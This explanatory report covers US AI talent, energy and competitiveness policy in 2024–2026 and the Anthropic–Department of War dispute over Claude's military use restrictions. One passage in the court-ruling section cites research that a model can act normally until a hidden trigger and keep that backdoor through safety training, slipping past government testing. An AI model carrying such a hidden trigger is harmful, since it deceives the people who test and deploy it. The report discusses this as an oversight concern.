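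Citizenship rules keep many of the people section 3.1 was meant to attract out of government jobs. A 1976 executive order reserves most career civil service jobs for US citizens and nationals, and only citizens can normally hold a clearance. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship, and an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa may first wait more than a decade for permanent residence. A researcher who arrived because of NSM-25 could join a frontier laboratory within months but might not be eligible for a cleared government job until the late 2030s. The clearance rule also limits which laboratory employees can read classified warnings about foreign spies.

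#### The hiring drive and the cuts

The Biden administration began recruiting AI specialists a year before NSM-25, when Executive Order 14110 launched what officials called an AI talent surge. The Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire for certain AI jobs without the usual ranking of candidates, and by July 2024 the White House counted more than 200 hires across the government. But the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote that despite years of admitting the problem, the government "still lacks a dedicated cadre of AI talent".

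Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day, with exceptions for national security. In February 2025, agencies began dismissing thousands of probationary employees, who have weaker job protection because they are new to their posts. This left the recent AI recruits especially exposed. On 1 March the government closed 18F, a team that built software for agencies. The US Digital Service, a similar team in the White House, now housed Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, and 21 of the service's staff resigned together in protest. Almost everyone at the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service left that spring.

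It is unclear how many of the 200 recruits were among those who left. The administration's supporters thought the civil service was too large and slow, and Musk brought in engineers. But the cuts did not select for technical skill, and they made government jobs less attractive, since job security had been one of the few advantages of working for the government rather than an AI lab. The cuts also left some graduates of CyberCorps, which pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for public service, unable to find government jobs. They risked having their grants turned into loans.

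### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who was by then advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army called the unit Detachment 201 and expected each of them to work about 120 hours a year.

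All four became lieutenant colonels, a rank that most officers take more than fifteen years to reach, and they skipped the usual basic training. They kept their civilian jobs, which largely solved the problem of pay. The arrangement also avoided a conflict between the two halves of Biden's talent policy, because a laboratory that counts as a national asset does not lose its best people when they serve the government for only three weeks a year.

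Critics objected that the officers would advise a customer of their own companies. Palantir was already a large Army contractor, and three days after the ceremony, OpenAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that Weil influenced the contract, and the department must have been negotiating it long before he took the oath, but people could see from the timing why critics worried about conflicts of interest.

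The Army said it would keep the four away from decisions that involved their employers. Federal criminal law also bars officials, including many part-time ones, from working on a particular matter, such as a contract, in which their outside employer has a financial interest. The law does much less to prevent conflicts of interest in general advice. If an officer from an AI company tells generals to buy more commercial AI, the advice may be right, but it may also enrich the whole industry without involving a particular contract. The officer may also learn what the Army plans to buy before the company's competitors do.

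The Army can manage these risks by publishing what the officers work on and giving smaller companies similar access. Keeping the officers off individual contracts is not enough, because a senior executive's most valuable influence is probably over what the Army decides it needs.

The commissions also gave the government a new kind of authority over people in the laboratories, because officers on duty must obey lawful orders and the Army can call up reservists in an emergency. Weil's oath did not bind OpenAI, which remained as free as before to decide how its models could be used.

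### The US Tech Force and the position in late 2026

In December 2025, less than a year after the freeze, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to support the programme, and some of their managers could take leave to serve in it.

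Scott Kupor, the office's director, argued that the civil service had too few young people and that many engineers would serve if they did not have to make a career of it. Critics noted that the administration was replacing a capacity it had just dismantled. They also objected, as critics of Detachment 201 had, that managers on leave from a company expect to return to it. This is less of a problem with recruits at the start of their careers, though many will hope for jobs at the same companies.

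Trump ended both sets of talent orders when he rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. For government recruits, he ordered a reserve of outside experts. The Special Competitive Studies Project had also promoted this idea, proposing a civilian corps modelled on the military reserves. The old policy on foreign researchers had already lost most of its effect. By late 2026 the courts had blocked the H-1B fee, but Trump had extended it in case the government won on appeal, and the Department of Homeland Security had proposed another fee that would cover graduates of American universities.

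Short terms and part-time commissions reduce the pay gap but do not change the rules on clearances and citizenship. If a Tech Force recruit needs a top-secret clearance and waits the average eight months for it after starting, a third of the two-year term will pass before the recruit can begin top-secret work.

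## The two economic assessments of the US position

Biden's orders on talent rested on the belief that the American AI industry was strong but depended on people from abroad. In the same part of NSM-25, section 3.1(c), he asked two White House councils for evidence. The Council of Economic Advisers had to analyse the market for AI talent, and the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy between departments, had to assess the private industry's competitive advantage. Both assessments were due by 22 April 2025, but the councils published them in January, before Biden left office, so they are public, unlike any work the intelligence agencies did under section 3.2.

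### How the economists counted AI talent

Biden had asked for an analysis of the talent market at home and overseas "to the extent that reliable data is available". The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* mostly counts university degrees. Federal statistics sort American degrees into 2,320 fields. After consulting people in the industry, the council's economists judged 154 of these fields relevant to AI and counted the degrees awarded in them in 2022. They classed 51 of the fields as relevant to software and 103 as relevant to hardware, though 87 of the hardware fields were only indirectly relevant.

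They preferred degrees to job titles because people change jobs. A machine-learning graduate who works in finance could move to an AI laboratory if the pay were high enough. They also wanted a broad list of fields. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 in computer science, so a narrow count would have missed most of the people who could do AI work.

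The list of AI-relevant degrees is probably too broad. It includes audio engineering technology and occupational safety. Mechanical engineering alone accounts for 13% of the growth in AI-relevant bachelor's degrees between 2010 and 2022, but few mechanical engineers will train a model. The count also leaves out people without degrees, even though the economists noted that OpenAI had hired researchers straight from high school. While the count is a fair measure of who might work somewhere in the industry's supply chain, it is a poor measure of the small group of researchers on whom a frontier laboratory's lead depends.

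### What the degree figures showed

The number of bachelor's degrees awarded in AI-relevant subjects more than doubled between 2010 and 2022, while master's degrees rose 71% and doctorates 48%. But non-citizens earned 59% of those doctorates in 2022, compared with about 20% of doctorates in other subjects.

In their summary, the economists put the non-citizen share at "nearly half", but by their own figures it had been above half every year since 2003. They wrote elsewhere that about half of all American science and engineering doctorates go to non-citizens, and they may have used this broader figure in the summary by mistake. An official who read only the summary would have underestimated how much the industry depended on foreign students.

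The economists' figures on demand for AI skills are harder to reconcile. They report that job postings requiring these skills rose 257% between 2015 and 2023, or about 17% a year compounded, but also that postings grew by an average of 31.7% a year between 2015 and 2022. If 31.7% were a compound rate, postings would have reached nearly seven times their 2015 level by 2022 and then fallen by almost half the next year.

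Postings may well have fallen in 2023, when many technology companies were cutting staff. The economists did not say how they calculated the 31.7%. It may be a simple average of the yearly rates, which overstates growth when those rates vary widely. For example, if postings double one year and halve the next, the simple average is 25% a year, even though the number of postings ends up unchanged.

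There is a shortage by either figure, but its size depends on which one is used. The number of bachelor's degrees relevant to AI software grew 8.2% a year, so demand grew about four times as fast by the higher figure and about twice as fast by the lower one. The number of doctorates grew only 2.9% a year. The economists warned that job postings and degrees are too different to compare in absolute numbers.

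### The comparison with China

China publishes its degree figures only in broad categories, such as "science", so the Council of Economic Advisers compared all science and engineering degrees. When the council tested this measure on American data, about a third of the graduates counted were in fields irrelevant to AI. By this rough measure, China awarded 65% more doctorates than the United States in 2018 and 99% more in 2022. It awarded nearly six times as many bachelor's degrees, with about four times the population.

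The economists also used data from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, to look at where top researchers worked. MacroPolo counted researchers as "top" if they had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers at US companies | 59% | 42% |
| Top researchers at Chinese companies | 11% | 28% |
| Most elite researchers at US companies | 65% | 57% |
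| Most elite researchers in China | Almost none | 12% |
| US institutions among the 25 most prolific | 18 | 15 |
| Chinese institutions among the 25 most prolific | 2 | 6 |

This is the most worrying evidence in the study, but it covers only two years. The economists referred to "companies", but universities supply many of the papers at NeurIPS, and MacroPolo appears to have counted them too. The data also assign researchers to the country where their employer is headquartered, so a researcher in Google's London office counts as American. Part of the decline may reflect secrecy, because American laboratories had begun to publish less of their best work, and researchers who stop publishing drop out of the count.

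To weigh quality against quantity, the economists used four percentages from the MacroPolo data to calculate that American universities had trained 90% more top researchers than Chinese universities had. Let N be the number of top researchers working in China. People with American doctorates made up 10.7% of N and were 6.7% of all top researchers with American doctorates, so American universities had trained about 1.6N. People with Chinese doctorates made up 75.2% of N and were 90.7% of all top researchers with Chinese doctorates, so Chinese universities had trained about 0.83N. The American total is about 1.9 times the Chinese total.

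An American doctorate was therefore much more likely than a Chinese one to lead to top research, given how many more doctorates China awarded. But the ratio describes people who had finished their training by 2022, so any improvement in Chinese doctoral programmes would take several years to show up in it.

### The paper on power and permitting

Biden suggested five areas for the second study: chips, capital, skilled workers, computing and its electricity needs, and companies with enough money and data to develop frontier models. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), subtitled "Power and Permitting" and published by the National Economic Council on 14 January, mainly covers electricity, which is only part of the fourth area. Biden had written only that the study "could" include the five areas, so the narrower scope did not violate his instructions, but it left most of the question unanswered.

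It does not seem to have published any other instalment. The talent study covered skilled workers, but officials had done some broader work, since the National Economic Council cited a pilot analysis of AI competitiveness by the White House science office, dated 7 November 2024. The published paper has only a few paragraphs on chips and capital. For the overall American position, it relied on a Stanford index for 2023 that gave the United States 70 points and China 40. It also describes Biden as having signed NSM-25 "last month", when he had signed it almost three months earlier, so its authors probably drafted the text in November and did not update it.

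#### Electricity demand

Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy forecast a share of roughly 7% to 12% by 2028. The high end would be nearly triple the 2023 share. Private forecasts varied even more. Wells Fargo expected AI's electricity use to rise from 8 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 652 in 2030. The National Economic Council reported Goldman Sachs's figure for AI as 400 terawatt-hours in a table and roughly 200 in the text, without explaining the difference.

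It attributed the uncertainty partly to a lack of information about companies' private plans for training new models. This is a problem for a government that wants to protect the industry's lead, because power lines take years to build and officials did not know how many the industry would need.

#### The wait for a grid connection

The best-known figure in the paper is a median wait of five years to connect to the grid, for projects built in 2023. The figure comes from lists of proposed power plants, which is what "interconnection queue" normally means, according to *Queued Up* (2025) from Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California. The paper introduces the figure just after describing interconnection as a process for "high-capacity users like data centers and energy sources", so a reader could easily conclude that a new data centre waits five years for power.

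A slow queue for power plants still harms data centres indirectly, because a utility that cannot add supply may refuse or delay large new customers. The effect varies by region. The National Economic Council reported that a shortage of transmission lines in Virginia was already slowing utilities' processing of new data centres.

The median also covers only completed projects. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, reports that only 13% of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn 75%.

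#### Permits

The National Economic Council listed four main sources of delay.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Building a new transmission line | 4 years on average |
| A full federal environmental impact statement | About 4 years |
| A federal permit to build near wetlands | 1.5 to 2 years |
| State and local zoning and land-use permits | Varies, sometimes years |

A company can seek most of these approvals at the same time, so adding the figures together would overstate the delay. The National Economic Council also acknowledged that the federal government does not specifically regulate data centres. Federal environmental review mostly affects the power lines and some federally funded power projects. States and local authorities decide much of the rest, so a president can shorten only part of the delay.

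The recommendations were therefore modest. One was to make wider use of categorical exclusions, which exempt routine kinds of project from detailed environmental review. Others were to reuse the grid connections at more than a hundred retired coal plants, make one federal office the contact point for data centre developers, and adapt the Army Corps of Engineers' standard wetlands permits. The list also included better forecasts of demand and its effect on household bills. Several items began with "explore" or called for further assessment, and none required new money from Congress.

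#### How far electricity limits the lead

Slow construction threatens the American lead only if rivals can build faster. The White House paper has some evidence that China can. China brought a lot of new clean power online in 2023 and planned to more than double its stock of data centre racks by 2030. Its regional grids are also younger on average than those elsewhere, so they need less investment.

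AI developers need both electricity and chips. The United States was short of electricity, while China was short of chips, and almost all Chinese AI models have been trained on American hardware. The power shortage had not deterred American investors, and real spending on data centre construction had doubled in two years. Some developers were training single models across several distant sites, so they did not need to find all the power in one place. Electricity limited how fast the industry could grow in 2025, but the National Economic Council did not show that the United States was about to lose its lead as a result.

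### Competition instead of "national champions"

The National Economic Council rejected the national champion approach, in which a government favours a company over its domestic rivals so that it can win abroad. The Council wrote that part of the country's economic advantage came from "promoting domestic competition rather than relying on national champions", and that officials should follow the same principle when granting permits and access to power.

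It argued that dominant companies keep investing in research, but mostly in research that suits their existing businesses. A company that sells cloud computing and develops models can refuse computing power to a rival developer or offer it on worse terms. Exclusive data contracts can have the same effect. The cost of entry was already high. OpenAI had spent $78 million on computing for a recent leading model and Google had spent $191 million, and such costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016.

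(The Council of Economic Advisers put the total cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, apparently the same model, at $130 million including staff. The two councils were probably using different methods. Renting computing at cloud prices costs more than using chips a company already owns.)

Biden's officials therefore told agencies to encourage new companies and to avoid giving waivers or legal safe harbours to dominant ones. This is their clearest statement of whom the government's help was for. They thought the government should give the industry a market in which a better laboratory could replace OpenAI or Google, and should not protect those two companies from that competition.

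The argument is sensible, though the assessment offered little evidence that competition explained the American lead. It cited one paper on how dominant technology firms direct their research, and did not compare the United States with a country that had chosen a national champion. In practice, if a region has enough spare power for only one very large data centre, officials who want the fastest result will give that power to the company with the most money. The National Economic Council did not say how much delay it would accept to help a smaller company.

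### The infrastructure order signed the same day

Biden acted on some of these ideas at once. In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier data centres. The target was to start construction by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies would pay for everything, according to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

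The leases came with conditions, as far as the law allowed. A company that owned or ran a frontier data centre on federal land would have to:

- buy enough new clean power to match its electricity use hour by hour;
- follow government security standards for model weights and other property at the site;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed or run there;
- report who had financed the project, and limit the role of investors whom officials considered a security risk;
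- offer the government access to those models for national security work, at market prices or better;
- plan to rent spare computing to start-ups on equal terms.

In NSM-25, Biden had left testing and security voluntary and asked for nothing in return for the government's help. Here he made them conditions of a lease. A laboratory could avoid these conditions by building on private land, so he was offering a bargain rather than regulating the industry. Still, the conditions show what officials thought they could fairly ask of a company that used public resources.

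He also tried to protect competition. The two departments had to consult the attorney general about how their choices would affect the market, and to pick at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified one applied. Probably few such groups could have financed a site, since the White House spoke of data centres using a gigawatt of power.

Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 in section 4 of Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025)). His officials complained that Biden's version "would have saddled" developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025)). The climate complaint has some merit, because a developer that must match its consumption with clean power every hour has fewer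 places to build. But the revocation also removed unrelated conditions on testing, security and government access to models.

Trump kept the idea of using federal land and also told the Commerce Department to support large projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or purchase agreements. A project could qualify if its sponsor committed at least $500 million, if it needed more than 100 megawatts of new power, if it protected national security, or if a department chose it. The first two tests favour large companies, and the order has no provision for small ones.

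The two administrations were closer on permits than their language suggests. Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same month, recommended categorical exclusions for data centres, as the National Economic Council had for power lines, while promising to "reject radical climate dogma", Utility Dive reported.

### The Council of Economic Advisers' report of January 2026

A year after the two studies, Trump's Council of Economic Advisers published its own survey, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, and the Council asked whether AI might cause a second such gap. It compared countries on investment, performance and adoption, and found the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. Several of the main figures need qualifying.

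| Measure | Figure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment in 2024 | US $109 billion, China $9 billion | Excludes state spending |
| Share of world computing capacity for AI, May 2025 | US about 74% | The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world total |
| Large AI systems in 2024 | US 154 of 331 | Includes any model about as large as GPT-3, from 2020 |
| Businesses using AI | 10%, 45% or 78% | Three different measures: use in producing goods and services, paid subscriptions, and any use by the organisation |

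The economists also put American private investment in 2024 at $94 billion. This probably comes from the same data as the $109 billion figure, since that is about $94 billion in 2021 prices.

State spending changes the comparison more. The economists cited an estimate that the Chinese public sector would spend $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding this to China's private investment in 2024 gives about $65 billion, which reduces the American advantage from twelve to one to less than two to one. This calculation understates the American lead because it leaves out American public spending and the rapid growth in American private investment during 2025. But it shows that the twelve-to-one ratio compares two countries that fund AI in different ways.

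The figure for computing capacity depends on how representative the sample is. If Chinese owners are more secretive about their machines than American ones, the true American share is lower than 74%. The count of large systems could include dozens from a country that has none near the frontier, because developers now train leading models with more than a thousand times as much computing as the threshold requires.

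The later report includes no measure of talent. A year earlier, Biden's council had described a falling American share of top researchers, and Trump had since imposed the $100,000 visa fee. The omission may have been innocent, since up-to-date figures are scarce, but readers got no warning that one of the industry's main strengths might be weakening. Much of the last part of the report is a defence of Trump's policies.

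Outside economists were more cautious about the pace of change. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*, Tara Sinclair of George Washington University had said in December that AI would need closer to 20 or 30 years to be really transformative, because people must first create new businesses to use it.

### Which warnings held up

The warning about the grid was largely right. The table combines figures from Berkeley Lab with those in three other reports: the previous year's edition, *Queued Up* (2024); the *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) by Advanced Energy United, a clean-energy trade group; and *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues. Their coverage differs, so small changes from year to year mean little.

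| Year the power plant began operating | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 months | Berkeley Lab |
| 2015 | 36 months | Berkeley Lab |
| 2023 | Nearly 5 years | *Queued Up* |
| 2024 | 55 months | Berkeley Lab |
| 2025 | 60 months | Advanced Energy United |
| First half of 2026 | 4.8 years | Interconnection.fyi |

The wait for a grid connection may have begun to fall in 2026, partly because developers withdrew projects. The seven regional grid operators dropped a total of 460 gigawatts from their queues between 2023 and 2026, after several of them tightened their rules, and most of the projects that left queues nationally were renewables and batteries (Wilson (2026)). Gas projects in the queues, meanwhile, grew 66% from the end of 2024 to mid-2026, reaching 305 gigawatts, according to Interconnection.fyi.

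Biden's officials had a different expansion in mind. On the day Biden signed NSM-25, Lael Brainard promised to meet AI's needs while "keeping residential electricity costs low and meeting our climate goals" (*Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, 2024). The National Economic Council then relied on a forecast of stable electricity prices for the following year. By June 2026, Advanced Energy United was saying that energy prices were rising nationwide and blaming slow grid connections, which its members have a commercial interest in speeding up.

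The forecast that data centres will use 7% to 12% of American electricity cannot be checked until 2028. Trump's economists repeated it unchanged in January 2026.

The National Economic Council was also right that the cost of entry would keep rising. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, more than two and a half times as much as Google's earlier model. The Council also correctly warned that other countries were using subsidies to attract data centres. The United Arab Emirates has since agreed to host several with OpenAI and Nvidia, and Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed AI company with a $10 billion venture fund. If the 74% estimate is roughly right, though, most of the world's AI computing was still in the United States in 2025.

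It is still unclear whether the warning about talent was right. The figures on top researchers end in 2022, before ChatGPT had changed the market for them, and neither administration has published a newer count. Visa registrations later fell, but the drop mostly concerns ordinary professional workers, so it can't replace a count of top researchers.

### What the indicators can tell a security planner

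None of the three reports measures security directly. The talent study excluded the seriousness of national security concerns from its analysis, and Trump's economists left out artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any intellectual task a person can, because it would lead to "a very different world". Those are reasonable limits for economists, but officials such as Sullivan wanted to protect the US lead partly because AI might improve very quickly.

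The figures are most useful for identifying shortages. Data centres need electricity to train models, so a five-year wait for new power plants is a problem regardless of one's view of AI's future. The figures are less reliable as evidence of an advantage because they mostly measure what goes into making AI. A $10 billion investment can still produce a bad model, or a good one that a rival copies.

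The government may also be unable to use an economic strength. The foreign graduates who earned 59% of AI-relevant doctorates can help an American company stay ahead, but they cannot normally get a security clearance to work on a secret military system. A data centre in Virginia adds to the American share of world computing even if all its chips serve private customers. The government can buy some of that capacity, or use emergency powers to claim priority, but ordinarily the owner decides who gets it.

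The economists also had no figures comparing how quickly the American and Chinese armed forces adopt new models. Scharre's argument about the Pentagon lacks the same comparison. How quickly the American armed forces adopt models depends partly on the terms on which laboratories are willing to sell to them.

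## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Department of Defense disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. (Trump gave the department a second name, the Department of War, in September 2025, and both sides used it in court.) The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions. When the company refused to drop them, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. NSM-25 was in force at the time, so agencies were still required to strengthen and protect the industry Anthropic belonged to.

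### The contracts and the two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the department's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had received an award of the same size in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July. By then Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it sold national security customers a special version of Claude called Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the relationship and sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

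Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But their terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

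In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to add similar wording to every department contract for AI services.

The bans went further than the law. No American statute forbids autonomous weapons, and the department's policy allows them under certain conditions. Agencies can also buy some data about Americans, such as location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records into profiles of individuals, which would take far too many analysts to do by hand.

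### From ultimatum to blacklisting

From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, but the argument also became public. In January, Amodei published a long essay warning against AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations.

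Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

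The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump announced the government-wide ban in a social media post. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase out Anthropic's products, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He also forbade every company that does business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

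Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, the first working day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

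### What a supply chain risk designation does

Congress created the designation to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive government systems. A foreign intelligence service might, for example, persuade a supplier to hide code in a router that the Army uses. An official who suspects this can exclude the supplier without following the usual procedure for barring a contractor.

Hegseth used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and so the company had to sue in two courts.

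| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The department won on 25 September 2026 |

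Under the older law, the secretary can exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that control weapons or carry intelligence. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The law gives him no power over other agencies' purchases, or over the business that defence contractors do outside those systems. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity therefore went well beyond what this law allows, and government lawyers later conceded that it had no basis in statute.

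The department could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, but it chose a rarely used law instead, as *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Yale law journal blog Notice & Comment, pointed out.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before any others. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime. Other parts of the Act allow the government to finance production and to demand information from industry. Biden used this last power in Executive Order 14110 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models.

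A priority order would have put the department ahead of other customers for Claude, but the department already had Claude and wanted different terms. Federal rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued both grounds, since it had never sold the military a version without the two bans. The government could have responded by citing the allocation power, which the president may use on conditions he thinks necessary. That argument is plausible, but it stretches a power designed for scarce goods.

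An order to change the model itself would have been harder to defend. Developers train models to refuse some requests, so removing a clause from the contract might not have stopped the model from refusing. The government would then have had to make Anthropic's engineers build something new, against the company's stated principles, which would have given Anthropic a much stronger constitutional objection. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court ruled on these questions.

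### Who should decide what the military does with a model

The department's first argument is that the president and Congress are accountable to voters and Amodei is not. If the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons is too loose, Congress can tighten it for every agency and supplier at once. Contract restrictions vary by company, and an executive can change them without public debate.

There is also a practical worry that a commander who has to interpret a company's policy during an operation may hesitate. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the department's complaint about a veto, because a missile attack would leave no time for a telephone call. Amodei, however, wrote that Anthropic had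 never objected to a particular military operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, put the department's position more moderately than Hegseth had. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

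Amodei tended to present Anthropic's arguments about reliability and values together. On reliability, he argued that Claude made mistakes that were unacceptable in an autonomous weapon, and that Anthropic knew the model's weaknesses because it had built and tested it. On values, Anthropic believed that AI makes possible a degree of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that removing the limits would betray the company's founding purpose.

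The reliability argument is easier for a military customer to accept, because manufacturers often say what their products can't safely do. But if a later model passed the department's tests, Anthropic would have no safety reason left to keep the ban on autonomous weapons. The objection to surveillance would get stronger, since a more reliable model would be better at surveillance. On that issue, Anthropic was asking the department to accept a limit that Congress had not imposed, and both the request and the department's refusal were within their rights.

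Neither side needed a court for the department to switch suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move, and Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers to choose from. The department's arguments justify such a switch, but they do not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the federal housing agency also had to give up Claude.

### The California rulings

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older law. In her judgment of 27 August, she made most of that block permanent, based on four main findings.

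Lin found first that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance in his post. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

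The second finding was that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations before acting on them. One of the main accusations, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, was wrong because Anthropic can't access a model once the department has installed it. The government's lawyers dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin answered that the department tests every new version and decides whether to install it.

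Lin's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can behave normally until it meets a hidden trigger. They also showed that standard safety training may fail to remove this behaviour, so a hostile developer might be able to get such a model past the tests. But the government gave Lin no evidence that its testing was inadequate. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only argument.

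Third, she ruled that the company did not fit the definition of a supply chain risk. The law targets covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had also broken the required procedure. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time.

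Lin called the designation arbitrary and suspected that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael's email of 4 March supported her view, because it showed that he was keen to sign a new contract, and an official who feared sabotage was unlikely to have been.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

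### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case proceeded. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

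Anthropic had estimated that losing its business with agencies and defence contractors could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The judges treated this as a private loss. Under the reasoning of NSM-25, serious damage to a frontier laboratory would also harm the country, so the judges should have counted it partly as a harm to national security. But losing some government-related sales would probably not have threatened the whole industry's lead, and the judges had good reason to be cautious about interfering with military supplies.

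At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, focused on how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Katsas thought it mattered little that Anthropic could not alter the installed model, because the department would need a very different one within three months (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

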